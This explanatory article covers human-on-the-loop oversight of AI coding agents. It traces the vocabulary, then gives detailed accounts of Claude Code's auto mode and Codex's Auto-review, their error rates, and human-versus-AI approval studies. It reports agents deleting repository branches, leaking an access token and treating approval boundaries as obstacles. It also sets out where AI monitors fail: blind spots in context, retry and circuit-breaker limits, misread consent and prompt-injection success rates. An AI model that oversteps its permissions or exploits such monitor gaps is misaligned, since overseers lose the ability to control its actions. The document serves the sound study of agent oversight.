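# AI in the Loop, Human on the Loop: Authority, Reporting and Intervention

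## What it means for an AI to be in the loop and a human on it

An artificial intelligence is *in the loop* when a decision process cannot produce a decision without it. A human is *on the loop* when the process runs by itself and the human, from outside it, can prevent, change or override what it does. When both are true, the AI does or approves each step of the work while a person supervises. In the better-known arrangement, a machine proposes an action and a "human in the loop" must agree before anything happens. Putting the AI in the loop and the human on it has spread quickly in software development, and has older counterparts in missile defence, driver assistance and the remote control of undersea vehicles.

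Kai Zhou, a software engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, started a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and in the morning he had three pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Zhou did not approve the agent's commands one by one. Under a setting called auto mode, a second AI model checked the riskier commands before they ran and blocked those it judged dangerous. Zhou often has three or four such sessions open at once and checks in when he needs to. This account comes from *Running auto mode in production*, which Vorwerck (2026) wrote for Anthropic, the company that makes the agent, Claude Code. It describes a satisfied customer's experience, which may not be typical.

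The *acting agent* is the AI that carries out the task. The *AI reviewer* is a separate AI that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of a human approver. Zhou is the *overseer*, the human on the loop. An *intervention* is anything he does to change what the system is doing or will do, such as pausing a session or rewriting its rules. *Escalation* means passing a decision to him instead of settling it automatically. In auto mode, this happens after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in one session.

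This arrangement is now common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, though users can still switch it off. Codex, a rival agent, has a similar setting in which a separate reviewer agent takes over approval from the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

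Developers were already moving in this direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Fewer approvals and more interruptions are what one would expect from people moving from in the loop to on it. However, manual approval was the default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may come from people gradually configuring the product to their preferences.

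Any check on an agent's actions, whether by a person or a model, has two error rates. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that the check lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. (Engineers often call these the false-negative rate and false-positive rate, as in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.) A developer who clicks "approve" every time has a false-alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100 percent. When harmful actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if both rates are low, because the rates have different denominators. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, and the check misses 10 percent of the harmful ones and blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will block 9 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocks will be mistakes.

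### Where the vocabulary comes from

The loop was originally a control loop. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. If a person performs one of those steps, there is a human in the loop. The phrase dates back to at least 1965, when a review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with a human in the loop (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*).

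Two categories were no longer enough once computers could run part of a task for a while and then hand it back. In what engineers called *supervisory control*, a machine senses and acts by itself for short periods under limited conditions, while a person monitors it, reprograms it from time to time and occasionally takes over. This suited undersea work because deep water is dangerous for divers, and a remote arm on a poor communication link is slow and clumsy if a person has to steer every movement. The National Research Council, the US scientific advisory body, wrote in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) that jobs of this kind give operators very high responsibility and very little to do.

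*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of these vehicles, and it became famous for its scale of ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a reworded version of the scale in 2000. The table paraphrases that version and adds the last column.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
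|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
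| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

The military made the phrase "on the loop" common. In 2009 the US Air Force published a plan for its drones up to 2047. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) summarised the plan as people increasingly monitoring events rather than deciding them, while keeping the authority to override the system. The definitions that most later writers repeat come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override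 them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons do both with no human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US weapons directive uses "semi-autonomous" where Human Rights Watch uses "in the loop".

Speed was the argument for moving people from in the loop to on the loop. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, telling a Senate committee in 2020 that some systems had to get away from the human in the loop to work "at the speed of relevance".

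### A causal test

*In* and *on* sound like distances, as if the person on the loop merely stood a little further back. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the distance with a difference in causal role. Their definitions, closely paraphrased, are these:

- A human H is in the loop with respect to a decision process P if and only if, and because, no causal chain of P can effectively generate a decision output without H's contribution.
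- A human H is on the loop with respect to P if and only if, and because, every default causal chain of P effectively generates a decision output, and there is also a chain in which H intervenes and thereby prevents, modifies or overrides the output that would have appeared, or P itself.

A default chain is one that unfolds when nobody outside the process steps in. Whether a person is in the loop therefore depends on every chain, while whether they are on it depends on the default chains and at least one other. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. A rough test is to imagine that the person has fallen asleep. If the process halts and waits, they were in the loop, and if it carries on, they were on it at most.

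When Zhou interrupts an agent and sends it in another direction, what happens next would not have happened without him, so he is as necessary to that outcome as a gatekeeper would be. This is why the two positions can feel alike to the person in them. But an overseer, unlike a gatekeeper, does not have to approve all the other outcomes before they can happen.

Baum and Laux write their definitions only for humans, but the wording does not depend on H being human. If H is an AI, the acting agent is in the loop, because there would be no command without it. The AI reviewer is also in the loop for every command that has to wait for its verdict. In Claude Code, simple rules let file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, so the acting agent is the only AI in the loop for those actions. A model that watched the commands the reviewer checks and raised an alarm while they ran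 would be an AI on the loop.

The extended test makes sense only for components that select among possible outputs. Otherwise it would count a network cable as in the loop, since no command runs without one. Refusals must also count as outputs, because a reviewer that blocks a command has made a decision rather than stalled the process.

An AI can be in the loop in two ways. When the acting agent is alone there, it decides whether to carry out its own proposals, and a harmful proposal becomes a harmful action unless a person steps in. Adding an AI reviewer puts a second check after the agent's own decision. If the agent proposes *h* harmful actions in some period, the reviewer's miss rate is *m*, and the human overseer stops a share *c* of what gets past the reviewer, then *h* × *m* × (1 − *c*) harmful actions take effect. With 10 proposals, a miss rate of 10 percent and an overseer who catches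 half of the remainder, 0.5 harmful actions take effect on average. The weak term is *c*, because it applies only to actions the reviewer has missed, which may well be the ones a person finds hardest to spot too.

### Approvals, vetoes and unread signatures

Baum and Laux use levels 5 and 6 of the ten-step scale to show what their test adds. At level 5 the screen shows a proposed action and waits for approval. At level 6 it shows the same action with a countdown, and the action goes ahead unless the person vetoes it. The person may see identical information at both levels and may even press the button equally often. But the move from a gate (required approval) to a switch (a chance to veto) is a change in kind, which the scale presents as one more increment of machine authority. If the person is distracted, the work is held up at level 5, but at level 6 the action goes through unchecked.

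When approval is compulsory, people may still approve requests without reading them. This is the usual end state of *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving requests without scrutiny after many routine ones. Under the causal test, such a person is still in the loop, because nothing happens without their click. Baum and Laux accept this result, since their definitions describe a person's position in the process and leave open whether the person does any good there. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A person who approves without reading doesn't meet that standard, and an attentive person on the loop may protect people better. The distinction matters in European law, where one rule concerns decisions made solely by automated means and another requires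 effective oversight. An unthinking approval might satisfy the first rule but fall far short of the second.

An overseer may watch closely, find nothing wrong and do nothing. If the output did not need the overseer's consent, the watching had no causal effect on it. Baum and Laux still count such vigilance as much of what good oversight consists of, because the overseer would have vetoed a defective output. The record of a single decision cannot show this, since it would look the same if the overseer had been asleep.

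Escalation is harder to fit to the definitions. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a chat channel for a human to review. If we treat the prototype as a single process, the reviewer was not in the loop, because most actions went through without a human. Strictly, the reviewer was not on the loop either, because that requires *every* default chain to end in an output, and the sensitive ones stalled until someone answered. The definitions fit if we treat the routine and sensitive actions as separate processes. The reviewer was in the loop for the sensitive actions, and anyone able to step in on the routine ones was on the loop for those.

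Baum and Laux recommend this kind of division, which they call process individuation, and illustrate it with a car. A driver who has to confirm each lane change is in the loop for lane changes. If the car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, the same driver is on the loop for routing.

### During, after and before

The same car brakes by itself in an emergency. A driver could in principle override the brakes, but the *intervention window*, the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm, is too short for a human to react. Baum and Laux conclude that the driver is not on the loop for braking in any meaningful real-time sense. A driver who can adjust the system's sensitivity, however, has another kind of influence, exercised in advance. Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of being on the loop according to when the person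 acts.

In the *synchronous* mode, the human monitors operations as they happen and can intervene at once. This is the only mode in which the human can change a decision as it is being made. In the *asynchronous* mode, the human reviews decisions at intervals after they have taken effect, such as in a daily log or a weekly audit, and changes how the system will behave from then on. In the *anticipatory* mode, the human sets limits and permissions before the system runs, then revises them based on what it did.

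The synchronous and asynchronous modes differ in whether the person can act before the output takes effect, regardless of how many hours pass in between. Baum and Laux therefore class a system whose decisions go out only after a batch review as synchronous, with a delay. This example is hard to reconcile with their treatment of signatures. If the batch cannot go out until a reviewer releases it, the release is a compulsory sign-off, and the reviewer is in the loop. The reviewer is on the loop only if the batch goes out at a set time unless somebody objects. Anyone who takes over a "review queue" would benefit from finding out which kind it is.

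The opposite worry is that rules set in advance are just design, since every design choice constrains what a system later does. Baum and Laux give three conditions that together distinguish anticipatory involvement from design: the rules apply to a live process, they fit a particular deployment, and the person can inspect the system's behaviour and revise the rules. The ability to revise matters most, because a limit that a manufacturer built in and nobody can change is design. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their own settings, and they can loosen or tighten that list whenever they like, so they are on the loop in the anticipatory sense.

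Baum and Laux expect anticipatory oversight to matter most for AI agents, which may act too fast, too opaquely and in too great numbers for anyone to review each action. Synchronous and asynchronous overseers judge whether a decision was acceptable, while anticipatory overseers judge whether the space of permitted decisions is narrow enough. Anticipatory overseers can work without hurry, but a rule covers only what its author foresaw.

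Zhou's role that night depended on the process. He was a synchronous overseer of the commands that ran at 2 a.m. only if he was awake and watching. Otherwise he had only the rules he had set beforehand and whatever he could learn from the results afterwards, and the AI reviewer was the only check that could stop a particular command. He was back in the loop for the decision to accept the three pull requests, provided that the code could not be merged without a person's approval.

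### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define the terms differently, using *supervision* for the whole field and dividing it into control and oversight. Control consists of operational measures, technical or human, that people take before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. It may be active, with people involved in real time, or passive, as with accident reports and appeals.

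Oversight that is meant to prevent failures needs a means of control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an anomaly detector that alerts a person, who then intervenes. The alert is part of oversight, but the intervention is a control. Without that control, the person could only watch the failure happen.

Manheim and Homewood's scheme classifies some safeguards differently from Baum and Laux's. A developer who approves each command exercises control for Manheim and Homewood, but Baum and Laux treat that developer as part of the process and so, in that role, not as overseeing it. A list of forbidden commands is a technical control for Manheim and Homewood and anticipatory involvement on the loop for Baum and Laux. The schemes are closest on the morning audit of a log, which is oversight for Manheim and Homewood and the asynchronous mode for Baum and Laux. They differ mostly in purpose.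 Baum and Laux's test identifies whose action a decision has to wait for, while Manheim and Homewood's division shows whether a safeguard acts in time to stop the harm, which is probably more urgent for someone planning an unattended run.

They are also more pessimistic about whether a person can keep control. They argue that control requires either limits defined in advance or immediate human judgement, and that neither is always enough. Engineers can specify the limits completely for a fuel injector but not for a general-purpose system in a changing setting. Human judgement fails when the system is too fast or when people don't understand what they are seeing. With code, for example, people can test a model's changes to a complex system, but watching the changes being made is not meaningful oversight, because even the system's own developers very often do not understand what a change will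 do. If that is right, a developer who watches an agent's every edit exercises rather little real oversight.

Manheim and Homewood also show that whether a human is in the loop can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Suppose a human inspector rejects faulty products at the end of an automated production line. The inspector oversees the process from outside if the system is only the automated part, but the same inspector is in the loop if the system includes the inspection. Where to draw the boundary is a management decision, they say, and it can affect how the firm runs the line.

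### The case for dropping the loop

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would abandon these terms, partly because whether a human is in the loop or on it depends on which process is meant. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes switching it on and steering, but on the loop if the process is only managing speed and distance. A British defence ethics card, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, makes the same point about an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot decides to launch the missile, which then finds its own way to the target, so the human is in the loop if the process includes the launch decision and out of it if the process is only the missile's flight. DiNapoli expects the problem to grow as AI systems become more general, because a system that does many things has no obvious single loop.

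The card draws a milder conclusion from the same facts, which is that writers should say which loop they mean. Baum and Laux in effect agree, since they hold that a person is in or on the loop only with respect to a stated process. Stating the process answers the charge of ambiguity, but whoever describes the system can still choose a flattering one. For example, "a human approves every release" may be true of a system that deleted a database while preparing a release. It is sensible to start from the harm instead. If the worry is deleted data, the relevant process is whatever ends in a deletion, and one asks whether a deletion can happen without a person's act and, if so, whether a person could stop it in time.

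DiNapoli's complaint about quality is harder to dismiss. Being in the loop requires no minimum contribution from the human, so an inattentive person counts as much as an attentive one. He cites the US Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time to do so that some critics regard the human as effectively out of the loop. He also borrows a list of nine roles from the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, which range from correcting errors to being a "warm body" whose presence preserves a job. If every one of these people is a human in the loop, a regulator learns very little from the phrase.

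That is correct, and Baum and Laux make a similar point when they insist that their categories are descriptive. DiNapoli would replace the loop with *meaningful human control* as the standard for choosing military targets. The word "meaningful" implies a threshold, but someone still has to define it, and any definition will have to mention whether the person can stop the action and has time to judge it. Those are facts about position and timing, which the older terms already describe once the process is clear. The quality of oversight has to be measured separately, and an obvious place to start is the miss rate of the person who approves the actions.

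Asking who is in or on the loop also draws attention to the person at the controls and away from the people who designed them. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait and ten sailors died. In its first report, the Navy blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the operators' errors more likely. The taxonomy only partly helps here, because its anticipatory mode includes people who set and revise the rules of a running system, but not the designers of a confusing screen who finished their work long before.

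DiNapoli's last objection, and in his view perhaps the most fundamental, is that the loop puts the machine at the centre and leaves people to find a place around it, when war is a human activity and the machine ought to be a tool. This is clearly appealing as a principle for the use of force, but it is a weaker reason to give up the loop terms, at least where an AI approves another AI's commands through the night. The machine is at the centre of that arrangement, and people who object to it need a plain way to say so.

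## AI reviewers that approve actions in place of a person

Anthropic and OpenAI both built AI reviewers in response to approval fatigue, and both have published enough detail for an outsider to trace how a proposed command is approved or rejected. Anthropic's Claude Code auto mode sorts the agent's actions by type and reviews the riskier types, whereas OpenAI's Codex Auto-review is used only when the agent asks to leave a restricted part of the computer.

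### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such behaviour *overeager*, meaning that the agent pursues the user's request but takes steps the user would not have approved. An agent may also do harm through an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test one, or by following a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page. It may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, because those were the failures it had examples of.

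Every action the agent proposes falls into one of three tiers. Tier 1 holds actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files or searching text, plus whatever the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these user permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Tier 2 holds edits to files inside the project folder, which also skip review because the developer can inspect and undo them through version control. Tier 3 holds everything else, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and the launching of subagents (other agents that the first agent gives part of its task). Only tier 3 actions go to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

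The classifier compares each of these actions with more than twenty default rules, which customers can edit. The rules cover actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company, switching off logs and deploying straight to production. The classifier can allow an action that breaks a rule if the user has authorised it, but its instructions define authorisation narrowly. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of branches that the agent selected.

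The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design) that runs in two stages. In stage 1, it gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs. If not, the same model gets the same material again with instructions to reason before it answers, and the second answer decides. A block needs both stages to agree, so adding stage 2 can only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate. It cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent, but raised the miss rate on a set of real overeager actions from 6.6 percent to 17 percent.

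Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot win approval by, for example, claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes the contents of files, web pages and command results, because they could contain injected instructions. A separate probe scans that material before the agent reads it and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

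The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it no longer had their requests.

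A classifier watching a subagent receives the first agent's instructions in place of the user's, so any delegated task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews a task when the agent hands it over and can refuse it. When the results come back, it reviews the subagent's whole history but only attaches a warning.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running without a screen for asking a person, the process ends instead.

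The limit matters because each retry gives the classifier another chance to err. Suppose an agent proposes one equally harmful action after another, and the classifier misses each of them independently with probability *m*. The chance that one gets through before the third block is 1 − (1 − *m*)³, which is 43 percent for a miss rate of 17 percent. With a limit of ten consecutive blocks, it would be 84 percent. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, since the agent usually finds an acceptable alternative after a refusal, and a classifier that has blocked an action once will probably block a similar one.

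### Auto-review in Codex

Codex relies first on a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. By default, the agent can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access and must ask before doing anything beyond that. Auto-review keeps these limits but has an AI reviewer, instead of the user, answer requests to exceed them. According to OpenAI, the reviewer handles requests to run commands with wider permissions, reach a blocked network address, edit files elsewhere, open a new website or use certain external tools. Requests to operate other applications on the user's computer still go to the user.

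OpenAI gives approval decisions to a separate agent because it optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, write Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. That optimisation creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their outputs, and the exact request, and it can run read-only checks to fill gaps. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. This access lets the reviewer check details such as where a job number came from, but it also means the reviewer could be swayed by text that Anthropic's classifier never reads.

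When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex passes its written reason to the main agent, with an instruction not to pursue the same result by other means and either to continue by a materially safer route or to stop and ask. A user who disagrees can approve the refused action for one retry, though the retry is also reviewed. A *circuit breaker* interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews. The limit of twenty in Claude Code's auto mode is a running total. An agent refused in every tenth review would therefore reach Claude Code's limit after 200 reviews, but it would never trip the Codex breaker if the refusals were evenly spaced.

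OpenAI illustrates the process with 10,000 actions from its own staff's use of Codex. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where they needed no review. The other 720 needed approval, and in manual mode each would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. People therefore received 3 requests instead of 720, in line with OpenAI's estimate that Auto-review stops for a human roughly 200 times less often. These proportions depend on how restrictive the sandbox is, and the illustration does not include a count of harmful actions among the 713 approvals.

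Inside OpenAI, the reviewer is one of several safeguards. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes sandbox requirements that staff cannot override, along with lists of permitted and forbidden network destinations. When a security alert goes off, another AI agent reads the Codex logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic measured its classifier's 0.4 percent false-alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, because each one required an agent to attempt something harmful in a real session and somebody to notice. With about nine misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

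OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues give no sample sizes for either figure. The second figure is also based on treating the user's approval as the correct answer, though OpenAI built the reviewer partly because users approve commands without understanding them.

Testers have misled both reviewers into approving actions they should have refused. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic by attacking it, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 percent to 7 percent, and it also fell on a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw.

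Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from another testing firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models rather than the reviewers. Without auto mode's checks, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models on average, so auto mode had very few attacks left to stop. Auto-review reduced the rate for OpenAI's model from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after these tests.

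*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, was much less favourable. It gave the agent 128 infrastructure tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, or the possible extent of the damage, was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The classifier reviewed 160 of them and missed 70.3 percent of the harmful ones, while blocking 31.9 percent of the harmless ones. Over all 253 actions the miss rate was 81.0 percent, partly because more than a third of them were project edits in tier 2, which go ahead without review.

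Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17 percent to a fundamentally different workload, and do not see a contradiction. Their tasks were all ambiguous by design, so their result does not imply that the system would miss four in five harmful actions in everyday use. However, ambiguous requests are not unusual, and asking an agent to tidy up old files is probably an example.

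A newer test suggests that some misses come from limits on what a reviewer can see. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command to clean and rebuild a project may delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on a build file. A reviewer that judges only the command's text cannot tell which will happen. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, the system restores the earlier state.

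The researchers ran Caper and auto mode inside Claude Code with the same agent and the same reviewing model. Across 682 tasks, 14.8 percent ended in harm under auto mode's built-in classifier and 10.0 percent with Caper in its place. On 102 tasks in which the damage was hidden inside a tool, 62.7 percent ended in harm under the classifier and 6.9 percent with Caper. The absolute rates do not transfer to Claude Code as customers run it, because the reviewing model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, not the one Anthropic uses, and the researchers were testing their own invention. But because everything else stayed the same, the difference is good evidence that seeing a command's effects helps.

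This seems at first to conflict with Anthropic's finding that its classifier did worse when it read more. The extra material was probably of a different kind. An agent's messages are partly its own framing of events, whereas a list of deleted files is a record. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier some factual information of this kind. It now supplies the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine.

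### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Judging whether a person would do better than an AI reviewer requires error rates for both. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the purpose and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

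The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved and allowed 6 that a person had refused. By subtraction, the testers and auto mode both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
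| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column for commands that auto mode allowed gives an estimate of how much a person adds behind an AI reviewer. Testers refused 6 of those 116 commands, about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. In the formula *h* × *m* × (1 − *c*) from the previous section, *c* is therefore about 0.05 for someone clicking through prompts. Putting such a person behind auto mode would have lowered the overall miss rate from 11.0 percent to 10.4 percent.

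Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only part of the result, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even near the start. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared much what happened in a test environment.

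In a second comparison, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was as serious as deleting production data, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real projects. But users were not assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also exclude harm in sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

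### The argument for replacing the human approver

Put together, the two companies' case has four premises:

1. People approve nearly every request, largely out of habit.
2. People who approve out of habit miss most of the harmful commands.
3. An AI reviewer misses far fewer, and blocks few harmless ones.
4. Constant requests drive people to switch the checks off, so careful human approval of every action is not the realistic alternative.

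It would follow that, for most users, an AI reviewer lets through fewer harmful actions than a person would.

The usual evidence that people approve actions out of habit is their approval rate. Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic in March 2026, and 97 percent according to its August article. A high rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve most of them too. OpenAI's reviewer approves around 99 percent of the actions sent to it, and OpenAI does not consider this a sign of inattention.

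The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. People evidently do push back when they have something substantial to judge. But a developer may reject a harmless plan because its design is wrong, so the two rates measure rather different judgements.

Independent surveys better support the claim about habit. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. About 64 percent often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, so their care with code did not carry over to actions. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70 percent against 43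 percent), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their care in such answers, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in records of people reviewing AI-written pull requests. Among 241 reviewers of code from GitHub's Copilot agent, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points, and the effort they put into their comments suggested habit more than well-founded trust.

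These results do not show that developers at work would miss 86 percent of dangerous commands, because the testers were not on their own projects and the setting may well have lowered their guard. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 30.8 percent said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment, as it did for all the testers. But high stakes do not seem to guarantee attention, since developers of safety-critical systems in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported *more* approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

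People can do much better than 13.6 percent under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the task required. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching ones.

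The conditions were easier in almost every way. Participants read a plain-language description of each action and made only 18 decisions, more than a third of which involved an unrequested action. A developer sees harmful commands far more rarely, in technical notation, and in the middle of other work. The stakes were also lower, since one of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport that most participants were happy to allow. The two percentages measure different things, but together they suggest that a person's miss rate depends heavily on how many requests arrive and how readable they are. If so, a company could also respond to approval fatigue by sending people fewer and clearer requests.

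Yan also tested a model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved them 46 percent of the time. Even if such a reviewer catches every unrequested action, the user's protection depends on the person who makes the final decision.

The claim that the AI reviewer misses less is strong for plainly dangerous commands but much weaker when the right decision depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic examined its classifier's misses and found that in most of them the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier took this to cover a command that overwrote the repository's history. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as a standing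 permission. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

This is the error a human approver is best placed to avoid, because users know what they meant, while the classifier has to infer it from a transcript. The August experiment could hardly detect this difference, because its commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user meant. The ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues devised do test how well the classifier infers intent, and it did badly on them. However, they had no human comparison, and users who approve without reading gain nothing from knowing what they meant. Anthropic now instructs the classifier never to approve actions that would leak data, even at the user's request, so anyone who wants such an action must run the command themselves or leave auto mode.

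Anthropic compares the AI reviewer with users who click "approve" out of habit, but there is good evidence that many users do even less. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users had at some point either bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python", which lets it run nearly anything. For these people an AI reviewer is clearly an improvement, since the alternative is no check at all.

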